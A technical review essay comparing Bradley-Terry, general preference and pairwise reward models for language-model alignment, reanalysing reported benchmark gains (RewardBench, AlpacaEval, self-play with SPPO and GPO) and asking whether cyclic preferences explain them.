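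### One response that beats a whole cycle

Huang and colleagues have another reason for adding a reward. Suppose several responses form a cycle and one more, A*, beats all of them, as when three mediocre answers beat each other in a loop but all lose to a good one.

A two-entry GPM cannot represent a response A* that beats every member of a cycle. Its vectors lie in a plane, and A* beats only the responses whose directions fall within the half-turn on one side of it. If all the cycle's members fell within a half-turn, they would have a consistent order and so could not form a cycle. Four entries are enough. The first two represent the cycle and are zero for A*. The last two form a vector that is the same for every member of the cycle, and A* has a vector there that beats it.

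The paper also claims that for any fixed vector size, there are cycles in which no response beats every member. The proof spaces the members of a cycle evenly around the circle, with the same angle in every block. Any other response's scores against them then follow a sine wave that averages to zero, so the response must lose to some of them if the cycle is large enough.

But this argument assumes a particular set of vectors for the cycle. Apart from their overall strength, the preferences within that cycle are the same as those in the four-entry solution, so a GPM with four or more entries could represent them with different vectors and still have room for A*. The proof shows that GPM can fail if training settles on vectors that leave no room for A*. HRC avoids the problem in either case, provided the clipping range lets the reward of A* outweigh the cyclic term.

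To test this, the team built artificial data from UltraFeedback with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. As in the earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each comparison in the cycle used a different criterion. The models first learned the dominant response, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then the cycle, except for the two-entry GPM, which never learned the cycle. HRC learned the dominant response faster than a four-entry GPM and ended with higher accuracy. The team doesn't report a BT result, though a plain ranking can get five of the six pairs right, or 83%.

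HRC's advantage over GPM matters only if cycles occur. Huang and colleagues point out that HRC 2+1 is almost a special case of a four-entry GPM, because a BT reward is a GPM block with one entry held constant. So if HRC 2+1 beats a four-entry GPM, the reason can't be that it represents more cycles. Only the comparison between HRC and BT bears on cycles.

### The RewardBench 2 results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and a model gets credit only if it ranks the correct one first, so random guessing would score 25%. The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so a prompt in a small domain counts for more than one in a large domain.

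| Model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BT | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| GPM, dimension 2 | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| GPM, dimension 4 | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| HRC, 2+1 | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| HRC, 4+1 | 57.12 | 70.67 |

Huang and colleagues highlight a gain of 1.23 points over the four-entry GPM. Compared with BT, HRC 2+1 gains 1.70 points on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama, or 33 and 32 more correct prompts. On Llama, it gets 18 more prompts right in Factuality and 19 more in Focus, but 8 fewer in mathematics.

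One would not expect cycles in these domains. Malik and colleagues produced the wrong Focus responses by slightly altering the prompt, so they miss what the user asked. A single score per response can rank a correct answer above three wrong ones, so cycles could again matter only through what the models learned in training.

### One or two prompts in Ties

The HRC paper's abstract singles out the Ties domain as evidence that the model handles "complex, non-strict preferences". Ties contains 102 questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. HRC scores 39.22 against BT's 37.25 on Gemma, a difference of two questions, and 74.51 against 73.53 on Llama, a difference of one question.

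The scoring is also a problem. The official Ties score measures whether every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. Only the second part penalises an arbitrary preference for red over green. But every Ties score in the HRC paper corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 102, which a weighted combination of the two parts would be unlikely to produce. Huang and colleagues probably counted only the first part, in which case a model could strongly prefer red to green without losing points.

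### How reliable is the gain over BT?

The paper reports one score per configuration, without repeated seeds or error bars. If we treat the prompts as a random sample, each average has a standard error of about 1.3 points on Gemma and 1.2 on Llama. Comparing two models on the same prompts is more precise, but it would require the results for each prompt.

Huang and colleagues also trained versions of HRC without some of its components, and these help to show how much the scores vary.

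| Version of HRC | Gemma 2+1 | Gemma 4+1 | Llama 2+1 | Llama 4+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 57.63 | 57.12 | 70.95 | 70.67 |
| Constant weight instead of gate | 56.49 | 56.76 | 70.55 | 71.04 |
| No reward clipping | 57.11 | 57.24 | 70.61 | 70.48 |
| No unit length | 56.84 | 56.78 | 69.98 | 71.25 |

Fifteen of the sixteen HRC versions beat the BT model on the same base. The versions average 57.0 on Gemma and 70.7 on Llama, 1.1 and 0.6 points above BT. Averaging over versions reduces the influence of one lucky run, so HRC probably has a small advantage over these particular BT models. But each base has only one BT run, and if that run was slightly unlucky, all eight HRC versions on that base would look better by comparison.

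Some evidence suggests that the BT baseline on Llama could be stronger. Malik and colleagues trained BT reward models with various learning rates and numbers of passes over the data, and their best one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Skywork data scored 70.5. Without Ties, where the scoring seems to differ, this model averages 70.3 over the other five domains, compared with 70.2 for HRC 2+1 and 69.4 for Huang and colleagues' BT model. The comparison slightly favors Malik and colleagues' model because they report the best score across settings and seeds. Even so, tuning could account for HRC's entire gain on Llama. Adding a second preference dataset raised their BT score to 72.8, a much larger improvement than HRC's.

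### What the gate might be doing

On Gemma, replacing the gate with a constant weight lowers the score of HRC 2+1 by 1.14 points, which is almost its whole margin over the best GPM and two-thirds of its margin over BT. Most of the loss is in Focus, where the model gets 23 fewer prompts right. But the effect is inconsistent. On Llama, the same change lowers the 2+1 model's score by only 0.40 points. It lowers the 4+1 model's score by 0.36 on Gemma but raises it by 0.37 on Llama. The highest Llama score in the paper, 71.25, comes from a version without unit length.

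If the gate does help, the reason may be something other than cycles. In HRC, the gate sets how much the second term counts relative to the reward. Since the second term carries some ranking, HRC can combine two rankings and weight them differently for each prompt. BT can do this without a gate, but a separate gate may make the weighting easier to learn.

A scalar model with the same gate would test this explanation:

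s(1,2) = [r(1) − r(2)] + λ × [u(1) − u(2)]

Here u could be the component of the response's unit-length vector along a fixed direction. The model would have the same layers and number of trained weights as HRC, but it could never produce a cycle. If it matched HRC over several seeds, cycles would not be needed to explain the gain. If HRC still did better, the cause could be cycles, unequal noise, or both. Huang and colleagues did not train such a model.

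They also don't report how a trained HRC performs when its second term is switched off at test time. The BT row in their results can't be used for this, because that model's reward never trained alongside a GPM term. A fair test would first move the ranking in the second term into the reward, as described above. If the score then stayed the same without the second term, the cyclic part would contribute nothing to the benchmark result, although it might have helped the reward to train. If the score fell, the comparisons that depend on the cyclic part would be those where the winner changed. New human labels on all pairs of responses to those prompts could show whether they contain majority cycles.

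## Classifiers that read both responses together

GPM and HRC read each response separately and compare the results only at the end. An older kind of general preference model takes the prompt and both responses as one input and predicts which response is preferred. This design can represent cycles because its predictions for different pairs don't have to be consistent with each other. It can also compare the responses as it reads them, which BT and GPM cannot do. Either ability could explain why it beats BT, if it does, but most of the evidence favours the ability to compare responses while reading.

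### PairRM and the A-or-B classifier

In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) built a system that collects answers from 11 language models and picks the best. They argued that good models often give answers that differ only slightly, and that even people struggle to judge such answers without comparing them directly. Their ranker, now usually called PairRM, joins the prompt and two answers into one sequence and feeds it to DeBERTa, a language model with 400 million parameters. DeBERTa's representation of each word in one answer can therefore depend on every word in the other. PairRM then gives each answer a score that applies only to that pair, and the difference between the two scores is the preference score.

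In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They labelled the two responses A and B and trained the model to output the letter of the better one. The probability that A is preferred is the model's probability for "A" divided by its combined probability for "A" and "B". They also trained a BT model from the same base on the same data and tested both on RewardBench.

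| Category | BT | Pairwise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 98.3 | −1.1 |
| Chat-Hard | 65.1 | 65.8 | +0.7 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 89.7 | +1.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 94.7 | +8.3 |

The pairwise model's average is about 2.5 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model's, and 85% of that gain comes from the Reasoning category. The Bradley-Terry model got four more items right in Chat, and the pairwise model got three more right in Chat-Hard.

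Cycles in people's preferences don't easily explain this pattern. Cycles should matter most in open-ended conversation, where the two models perform almost equally well. Reasoning items pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, so these items contain no cycles.

The two training recipes also differed. Dong and colleagues trained BT in batches of 512 examples with a learning rate of 0.000002. They trained the pairwise model in batches of 128 blocks, each containing several examples, with a learning rate of 0.000005. The pairwise model also kept the language model's output layer, while BT used a new one trained from scratch. Any of these differences could account for part of the 8.3-point gap, given that the BT baseline on Gemma varied substantially between two teams' runs.

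A model that gives each response a single score can still do well on Reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained a BT model on Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly newer base, with the Skywork data. It scored 96.47, above the pairwise model's 94.7. Their GPM, which can represent cycles but reads each response separately, scored between 94.82 and 96.40 on the same Llama base, so it never beat BT on that base. On Gemma, GPM beat BT in Reasoning, but only against the weak original baseline.

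### Finding the point where two answers differ

RewardBench's coding items pair a working program with a buggy version. A scalar reward model scores each program separately, so it has to detect the bug without any hint of where it is. A model that reads both programs together can find the line that differs, and then only has to classify which version of that line is correct.

Suppose a scalar model detects the bug 60% of the time and otherwise gives both programs the same score. Guessing on the remaining 40% brings its accuracy to 80%. Suppose also that a classifier that reads both programs together always finds the changed line and picks the correct version 95% of the time. The working program is better in every pair, so a perfect ranking exists and BT could represent it. The scalar model is less accurate because the bug is harder to detect when it reads each program separately.

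PairRM is a good test of this idea because its training labels come from a single score per response and so contain no cycles. For each prompt, Jiang, Ren and Lin scored every candidate with BARTScore, an automatic measure of how closely a text matches a reference answer, and labelled the higher-scoring candidate in each pair as the winner.

PairRM still did better than SimCLS and SummaReranker, two rankers that score candidates separately. Picking a candidate at random gave an average BARTScore of −3.76, and always picking the best one gave −2.87. PairRM's choices closed 70% of that gap, compared with 61% for SimCLS and 57% for SummaReranker. In rankings based on ChatGPT's comparisons of all 11 candidates for each prompt, PairRM's choices had an average position of 3.20, compared with 3.50 for SimCLS and 3.66 for SummaReranker. The rankers also differ in architecture and loss, so joint reading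 may not explain all of PairRM's advantage.

The team also tested PairRM on summarising news, writing sentences from given concepts, and translating Chinese into English. To choose among the candidates, it tried two methods relevant to cycles. The first compares the current best candidate with each remaining one in turn and keeps the winner, so direct comparisons decide the result. The second adds up each candidate's preference scores against all the others, in both orders, and picks the candidate with the highest total. This total equals the least-squares reward from the earlier triad calculation, up to a constant factor, so the resulting ranking cannot contain a cycle.

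| Method | Summaries (ROUGE-1) | Sentences (CIDEr) | Translations (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 44.56 | 15.48 | 19.29 |
| SummaReranker | 47.16 | 15.29 | 19.40 |
| PairRM, direct comparisons | 47.29 | 15.93 | 20.36 |
| PairRM, one total per candidate | 47.39 | 15.86 | 20.47 |

Reducing PairRM's comparisons to one total per candidate barely changes its scores, and on two of the three tasks it improves them slightly. Totals cannot form a cycle, so any gain PairRM has over SummaReranker remains when cycles are impossible. But all three measures compare a single text with reference texts, so a model could not score higher on them by capturing cyclic preferences. The result could be different with human judgements.

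The variation in SummaReranker's results also fits the joint-reading explanation. It does nearly as well as PairRM on summaries, but barely improves translations and makes the short sentences slightly worse. Jiang, Ren and Lin suggest that short candidates resemble each other more, so a ranker that scores each one alone has more trouble capturing their differences.

### Later comparisons on equal data

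A more recent comparison is less favourable to pairwise models. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) compares a BT model with a PairRM-style model, both trained from Gemma-2-27B with the same data and settings as far as each design allowed. These are their scores on four reward-model tests.

| Test | BT | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 87.1 |
| PPE Preference | 68.3 | 65.8 |
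| PPE Correctness | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.0 |

The pairwise model scores 5.4 points higher than the BT model on RewardBench but lower on both parts of PPE, and their averages are almost equal. BT leads by 2.5 points on PPE Preference, which measures agreement with human choices. If cycles in human preferences gave pairwise models a large advantage, the pairwise model should score higher there.

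The joint-reading explanation doesn't easily explain the results on PPE Correctness. That benchmark uses tasks with verifiable answers, where Dong and colleagues' results suggest a pairwise model should do better, yet BT leads by 1.9 points. One possible reason is that joint reading helps most when the two responses share most of their text, as a program and its buggy copy do, and less when they are independent solutions to a maths problem, which may differ in every line. Comparing the models on test pairs with more and less shared text would test this.

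Like *Inference-Time Scaling*, *ReinDriveGen* (2026) compared the two designs. It trained both on top of the same frozen image model to judge pictures of vehicles in generated driving scenes. The pairwise version reached 95% accuracy on the test set and the scalar version 91%. The paper attributes the difference to direct contrast between the two images, but a pairwise model can also represent cycles, so the result does not rule out cycles as a cause. It is also weak evidence about how the designs compare on text.

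### When the order changes the verdict

Swapping the two responses can change which one a pairwise classifier picks, a flaw that BT and GPM avoid by design. In a model like Llama, each word can draw only on earlier words, so the model processes the second response in light of the first but not the other way round. Showing the responses in random order during training reduces the problem. PairRM, trained this way, picked the same winner after a swap more than 90% of the time, but Zhang and colleagues note that the outputs of such models can remain highly asymmetric.

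The order of the two responses can change accuracy greatly. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the pairwise reward model RRM-7B on instruction-following and found that its accuracy ranged from 75.8% to 29.6% depending on the order. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which pairs correct mathematical proofs with incorrect ones, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a smaller model specialised in proofs, the figures were 94.9% and 9.8%, so it nearly always chose the first proof.

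Order effects can create false cycles. Suppose the true scores follow BT, with s(1,2) = s(2,3) = 0.5 and s(1,3) = 1, and the classifier adds 1.2 to the score of whichever response comes first. It then favours 1 by 1.7 when 1 is shown before 2, favours 2 by 1.7 when 2 is shown before 3, and favours 3 by −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 when 3 is shown before 1. These verdicts form a cycle, even though the true scores rank 1 above 2 and 2 above 3.

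Averaging the scores from both orders removes the bonus for coming first if that bonus is the same in both orders. With response 3 first, the score for 3 over 1 is 0.2. With response 1 first, the score for 1 over 3 is 2.2, which is −2.2 for 3 over 1. The average is −1, the true value. If the bonus differs between orders, it doesn't fully cancel, but swapping the responses still only flips the sign of the averaged score, so the same response wins in either order. That result can still be wrong, and the averaged results for three responses can still form a cycle.

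Averaging accuracy over both response orders can hide position bias. *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that a pair counts as 50% correct if the verdict flips when the responses are swapped, so a model that always picks the first response scores 50%, the same as random guessing. *FormalRewardBench* gives credit only if the model is right in both orders. By that standard, DeepSeek-Prover scores 9.4%, compared with 13.7% when it rates each proof separately.

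Other teams account for response order during training. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) runs the model on both orders and trains on the difference between the two outputs, which makes the preference score antisymmetric. It reports that scoring the responses jointly matches human choices more often than scoring each response directly. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) puts both orders into the same training batch and adds a penalty for inconsistent verdicts.

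Using both orders doubles the computation. Comparing every pair among 16 responses to one prompt then takes 240 passes through the model, while BT needs 16. That was one reason Dong and colleagues used their BT model, not the more accurate pairwise one, to rank responses when they trained a chatbot. They also found it easier to subtract a length penalty from a reward, and judged the BT model comparable except in reasoning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice at Meta. The team trained both types from Llama 3.1 70B and used the scalar one to guide reinforcement learning, but evaluated the resulting chat models with both, so that a chat model that had learned to exploit the flaws of one would be less likely to pass.

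### Turning comparisons back into scores

A simple control could help separate the effect of reading both responses together from the effect of modeling cycles. For each prompt, the pairwise model compares every test response with the same fixed set of rival responses, in both orders. A response's score is its average win probability across these comparisons. Picking the higher-scoring response in each original test pair rules out cyclic verdicts.

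If accuracy barely falls, the pairwise model did not need cycles to beat BT. A large fall would be harder to interpret. The two test responses no longer appear in the same input, so the model can't compare them directly, and the control removes much of the benefit of joint reading along with the cycles. Unequal noise could also lower accuracy, because average win rates misorder triads like Xing's.

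A second version keeps the direct comparison by adding the two test responses, a and b, to the set of rivals. It sums preference scores, as PairRM does. The gap between the totals for a and b is then

2s(a,b) + the sum over the other rivals c of [s(a,c) + s(c,b)].

Each bracket compares a with b indirectly, through c. Under BT, every bracket equals s(a,b), so the winner stays the same. In a cycle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the bracket is negative and counts against a. If a and b are nearly identical, their scores against c should almost cancel, so the direct comparison decides the winner. The set should contain only a few other rivals, because the brackets from many rivals would outweigh the direct comparison.

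If accuracy fell only in the first version, the gain would probably come from joint reading. If it fell in both, cycles and unequal noise would remain possible explanations, as would errors in the indirect comparisons. If it fell in neither, the pairwise model would have learned something that one score per response can represent, perhaps because of its training recipe or output layer.

*Think Before You Score* warns that rewards built from a few comparisons depend on which rivals are chosen, so the test should be repeated with a second set. In an extreme case, the only rival is an empty response, which *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* suggests as a way to get independent scores from a pairwise model. Scoring this way takes little compute, but it gives the model no content to compare the response with.

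## Self-play training with a Bradley-Terry judge

The main use of a preference model is to train a language model. General preference models are supposed to help most in self-play training, where a language model learns to win comparisons against its own samples and a preference model (the training judge) picks the winner. Researchers usually justify self-play by citing cycles in human preferences, but it also works with a BT judge, whose preferences cannot form a cycle. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, BT is a better judge than GPM after adjusting for answer length. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, BT achieves 70% of HRC's gain with one base model for the judges and 99% with the other.

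### Alignment as a two-player game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat alignment as a game between two language models. Each model has a policy, which gives every possible response to a prompt a probability. Both players draw a response, and each player's payoff is the chance that the judge prefers its own. The win rate of policy π against policy π′ is

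P(π ≻ π′) = the average of p(y, y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

The aim is to find the policy whose win rate against its worst opponent is as high as possible:

π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)].

A policy wins half its games against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%. A solution guarantees 50% against any opponent. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

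The paper illustrates this with three responses and three groups of people. The first group always prefers response 2 to 1, the second always prefers 1 to 3, and the third always prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the first group makes up 30% of the population and the others 35% each, then 65% of choices favour 2 over 1, 67.5% favour 1 over 3, and 67.5% favour 3 over 2, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

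A BT reward is slightly higher for response 1 than for the others, so a model trained only to maximise it always gives response 1. The Nash equilibrium gives responses 1 and 2 with probability 35% each and response 3 with probability 30%. If the first group grew to just over a third of the population, the reward-trained model would switch to response 2, while the equilibrium probabilities would barely change. Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture represents a divided population better.

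### One step of SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, approximate this equilibrium with a method called SPPO. In each round, the current model π_t writes several responses to each prompt, and the judge compares them with one another. A response's average chance of winning these comparisons estimates P(y ≻ π_t), its win rate against the current model. The ideal update is

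π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ π_t)),

where η sets the size of the step. In practice, SPPO trains the model so that ln[π(y)/π_t(y)] comes close, in squared error, to η × [P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2]. Responses that win more than half the time become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

In one example, a BT judge assigns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to three responses, η is 1, and the current model usually gives the response with reward 0.

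| Response | Probability before | Win rate against the model | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 76.0% | 25.6% |
| 2 | 30% | 56.9% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 35.5% | 42.7% |

The next round starts from the new probabilities. The opponent is now slightly stronger, so every response's win rate falls a little, but response 1 still has the highest, and its probability keeps rising until the model almost always gives it. With a cyclic judge, the process can instead settle on a mixture of responses. If 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1 with the same probability, and the model gives each a third of the time, each wins exactly 50% of the time and the model's probabilities stay the same.

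Within a round, SPPO reduces the judge's comparisons to one number per response, its average win rate, and a scalar reward could supply the same numbers. Cycles can therefore affect training only because the win rates change as the model changes, which takes at least two rounds.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proves a similar result for a game that penalises drift from the starting model. If the judge's scores are close to reward differences, the first step of the algorithm is nearly the same as ordinary RLHF with each response's average score as its reward. The part of the scores that reward differences don't capture starts to affect training at the second step. So if a judge is better because it captures cycles, its advantage should be close to zero after one round and appear later. With only a few samples per prompt, the cyclic part won't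 average out exactly, but what remains in the first round is mostly noise.

### What a Bradley-Terry judge rules out

Suppose the judge is a Bradley-Terry model and nothing penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point. Let y* be a response with the highest reward. It beats or ties every other response, so a policy that always gives y* wins at least 50% of the time against any opponent. A policy that sometimes gives a lower-reward response wins less than 50% of the time against y*, so it cannot be an equilibrium. The equilibrium policies are therefore exactly those that give only highest-reward responses, and ordinary reward maximisation leads to the same policies.

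A Bradley-Terry (BT) judge cannot represent cyclic preferences, so using one is a natural ablation for self-play. If a language model still improves with a BT judge, cycles in the judge's preferences cannot be the reason.

A conclusion is harder to draw when a general judge does better than BT. The proof assumes only that there is a response no other response beats, so it also covers every judge that satisfies WST, and judges whose cycles occur only among weaker responses. A general judge can also lead to a better equilibrium when preferences contain no cycle. In Xing's triad, A narrowly beats both B and C, so the true equilibrium is to always respond with A. But a BT judge fitted to balanced data ranks B first, so self-play with that judge would end at B.

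When self-play penalises drift from the reference policy, whether its equilibrium under BT matches the RLHF solution depends on the payoff. Koriyama and Liang show that the match is exact if the payoff is the preference score. SPPO instead uses the win probability, which cannot exceed 1, and the match is then close only when the reward differences are small.

Munos and colleagues also warn that maximising reward and maximising win rate can favour different models even when BT holds perfectly. Suppose one model always gives responses with a reward of 2, while another gives responses with a reward of 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second model's average reward is twice as high, but the first wins 53% of their comparisons. Self-play with a BT judge can therefore produce a different model from ordinary RLHF if neither method can train a model to give the best response every time.

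### GPM and BT as judges

Zhang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran three rounds of SPPO with either a BT or a GPM judge. They built each judge in two sizes, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. They also ran their own variant, General Preference Optimization (GPO), which replaces the average win probability with the average preference score.

With a BT judge, GPO is equivalent to RLHF. A response's average score is its reward minus the model's average reward, which is the same for every response. Each exact step therefore multiplies the probability of y by exp(r(y)/β), up to normalisation, where β controls the step size. Three steps give π_0(y) × exp(3r(y)/β), which is the standard RLHF solution with a penalty of β/3 instead of β.

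The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Such evaluators tend to favour longer answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which removes the estimated effect of length. Before training, the model had a length-controlled win rate of 23.07%, a raw win rate of 23.34% and an average answer length of 1,959. These are the results after three rounds.

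| Judge size and method | Judge | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | BT | 40.01 | 42.12 | 2,136 |
| 2B, SPPO | GPM | 36.06 | 45.61 | 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | BT | 42.21 | 44.20 | 2,151 |
| 2B, GPO | GPM | 37.74 | 48.25 | 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | BT | 42.55 | 40.92 | 1,948 |
| 8B, SPPO | GPM | 39.45 | 41.64 | 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | BT | 40.37 | 38.56 | 1,969 |
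| 8B, GPO | GPM | 38.98 | 41.54 | 3,249 |

(The paper gives lengths in tokens, but the figures look more like the character counts that AlpacaEval usually reports.)

Models trained with the BT judge have higher length-controlled win rates in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Models trained with GPM have higher raw win rates in all four, and their answers are always longer. The paper's claim that GPM improves on BT in alignment is based on the raw win rates. Scores are much higher with a second evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, but the BT-trained models still have the higher length-controlled win rate in every comparison, though in one case by only 0.12 points.

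Wu and colleagues reached a length-controlled win rate of 38.77% from the same starting model, using PairRM, which can represent cycles, as the judge. The same training method with the 2B BT judge, which can't represent cycles, gives 40.01%. SPPO can therefore achieve its headline result without cycles in the judge. This doesn't show that BT is the better design, because the BT judge is about five times as large and was trained on different data.

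Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM's longer vectors may capture the value of comprehensive answers that address several needs at once. They may be right, but BT can also represent a preference for longer or more complete answers. Longer answers also did not always help. With the 8B GPM judge, the average answer length under GPO rose from 2,115 to 3,249 in the last round, while the length-controlled win rate fell from 40.81% to 38.98%. The score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of 10, fell from 8.13 to 7.54, below the untrained model's 8.03. In the other three comparisons, BT and GPM finished within 0.13 points of each other on MT-Bench.

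The team also tried a length-normalised version of GPO for one round. With 2B judges and GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, GPM scored 45.55% and BT 45.51% on length-controlled win rate. Both scores were lower than with ordinary GPO. Length normalisation nearly removed the gap between the judges but did not shorten the answers. With the GPM judge, their average length was 2,112, compared with 2,102 after one round of ordinary GPO.

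### HRC as a judge

Huang and colleagues used the same three-round design, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their judges were BT, a four-entry GPM and HRC 4+1, each trained on Gemma-2B and on Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested HRC with a schedule that changes the weights of its two parts between rounds. Besides AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, they used Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which they report the raw win rate against an older version of GPT-4. Each cell below gives the result with the Gemma judge, then with the Llama judge.

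| Judge | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.13 | 29.9 | 8.07 |
| BT | 40.08 / 40.56 | 40.9 / 43.7 | 8.08 / 7.99 |
| GPM | 40.25 / 41.14 | 42.1 / 41.2 | 7.70 / 7.55 |
| HRC | 43.00 / 40.62 | 43.6 / 44.6 | 8.11 / 8.21 |
| HRC with schedule | 44.75 / 41.90 | 46.8 / 44.7 | 8.24 / 7.86 |

With Llama judges, BT, GPM and HRC score within 0.6 points of one another on AlpacaEval. With Gemma judges, GPM scores 0.2 points above BT, and HRC scores 2.9 points above BT. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the standard error of one score is at most about 1.7 points. The paper also reports only one training run per judge. HRC's lead with the Gemma judge could be real, but confirming it would take more runs.

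Even if the lead is real, cycles don't explain its timing. HRC was 2.4 points ahead of BT after one round, 2.1 after two and 2.9 after three. Most of the advantage was therefore present after the first round, when cycles should have had almost no effect. GPM can also represent cycles, using the same number of dimensions as HRC's second term, but gained almost nothing from this on AlpacaEval.

Length may again affect the Arena-Hard results, since those scores are not adjusted for it. On AlpacaEval, answers from models trained with the Gemma-based HRC judge had an average length of 2,191, compared with 2,049 for BT. The paper says GPM inflates answer length to 2,168, but that is lower than HRC's figure without the schedule.

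To check their evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, Huang and colleagues asked one person to judge 500 AlpacaEval pairs, and the person agreed with it on 88% of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini also ranked HRC with the schedule first, GPM second and BT third. These checks make the ranking more credible, but they leave out HRC without the schedule, so they can't show which part of the method helped. A test on a larger starting model, Gemma-2-9B-it, also leaves out HRC without the schedule. In that test, BT judges raised the length-controlled win rate from 38.38% to 48.79%, while HRC with the schedule raised it to 52.20%.

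### Changing the weights between rounds

The schedule multiplies the two parts of HRC's score by weights that depend on the round t and a constant λ:

s_t = (1 + λ/√t) × [reward difference] + (1 − λ/√t) × [GPM term].

Huang and colleagues hypothesize that a model should first learn general quality from the reward and then finer, possibly cyclic preferences from the GPM term. They tested this on AlpacaEval with the Llama-based judge.

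| λ | Weights on the reward, rounds 1 to 3 | Weights on the GPM term, rounds 1 to 3 | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 2.41, 2.15 | −1, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.15 |
| 1 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.90 |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 40.62 |
| −1 | 0, 0.29, 0.42 | 2, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.66 |
| −2 | −1, −0.41, −0.15 | 3, 2.41, 2.15 | 37.27 |

Stressing the reward early gives 41.90%, equal weights give 40.62%, and the reverse order gives 38.66%. The paper presents this as support for learning the ranking first. But with λ = 1, the reward has more weight than usual in every round, and the GPM term never reaches half its normal weight. The result could mean that the order matters or that the GPM term should have less weight throughout. A run with constant weights that favour the reward, or a run on the reward alone, would distinguish these explanations.

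In the first round with λ = 1, the GPM term has a weight of zero, so the judge is just HRC's scalar reward at double strength. After that round, the model trained with the Gemma version of this judge scored 40.33%, compared with 39.72% with the full HRC judge and 37.35% with the separately trained BT judge. With Llama judges, the scores were 39.84%, 38.58% and 38.85%, respectively. In both cases, HRC's scalar reward alone was a slightly better judge than the full HRC. On Gemma, its three-point lead over BT was as large as the full HRC's lead after three rounds.

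A scalar reward can therefore produce HRC's advantage on AlpacaEval. Training alongside the GPM term may have improved the reward, doubling the reward's strength may have helped, or the Gemma BT judge may have come from a weak training run. The evidence that the GPM term helps is stronger on Arena-Hard. After one round with the Gemma judges, the reward alone scored 36.7%, the full HRC 39.3% and BT 32.9%.

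The extreme settings of λ give one term a negative weight, which Huang and colleagues say has no clear interpretation. With λ = 2, the GPM term has a negative weight in all three rounds, so any cycle in it is reversed. The score is still 40.15%, only half a point below the score with equal weights. With λ = −2, the reward has a negative weight in all three rounds, but the model still improves from 33.13% to 37.27%.

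A purely cyclic GPM term is unlikely to have produced that improvement while the reward pushed the model towards worse responses. The term probably contains a good deal of ranking information, as its non-zero average vector also suggests. Part of the improvement may also depend very little on the judge's preferences. A control run with a judge that picks winners at random would show how large that part is.

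### Other sources of the gains

Repeated training on fresh samples may explain the improvement. With the 2B BT judge, the length-controlled win rate in Zhang and colleagues' SPPO runs rose from 23.07% to 31.95%, 36.00% and 40.01% over the three rounds. Training on the judge's feedback on new samples can correct mistakes the current model still makes, whereas the first round's samples contain only the starting model's mistakes. But three rounds also involve three times as much training as one. Neither team compared them with three passes over the first round's samples, so their results can't separate the effect of fresh samples from that of more training.

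Fresh samples can't fully explain SPPO's results. Wu and colleagues report that SPPO beats iterative versions of DPO and IPO, which train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and also draw new samples each round. They attribute the difference to the loss. A pairwise loss can widen the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected responses without making the preferred one more likely, while SPPO sets a separate target for each response. That advantage would exist even if preferences contained no cycles.

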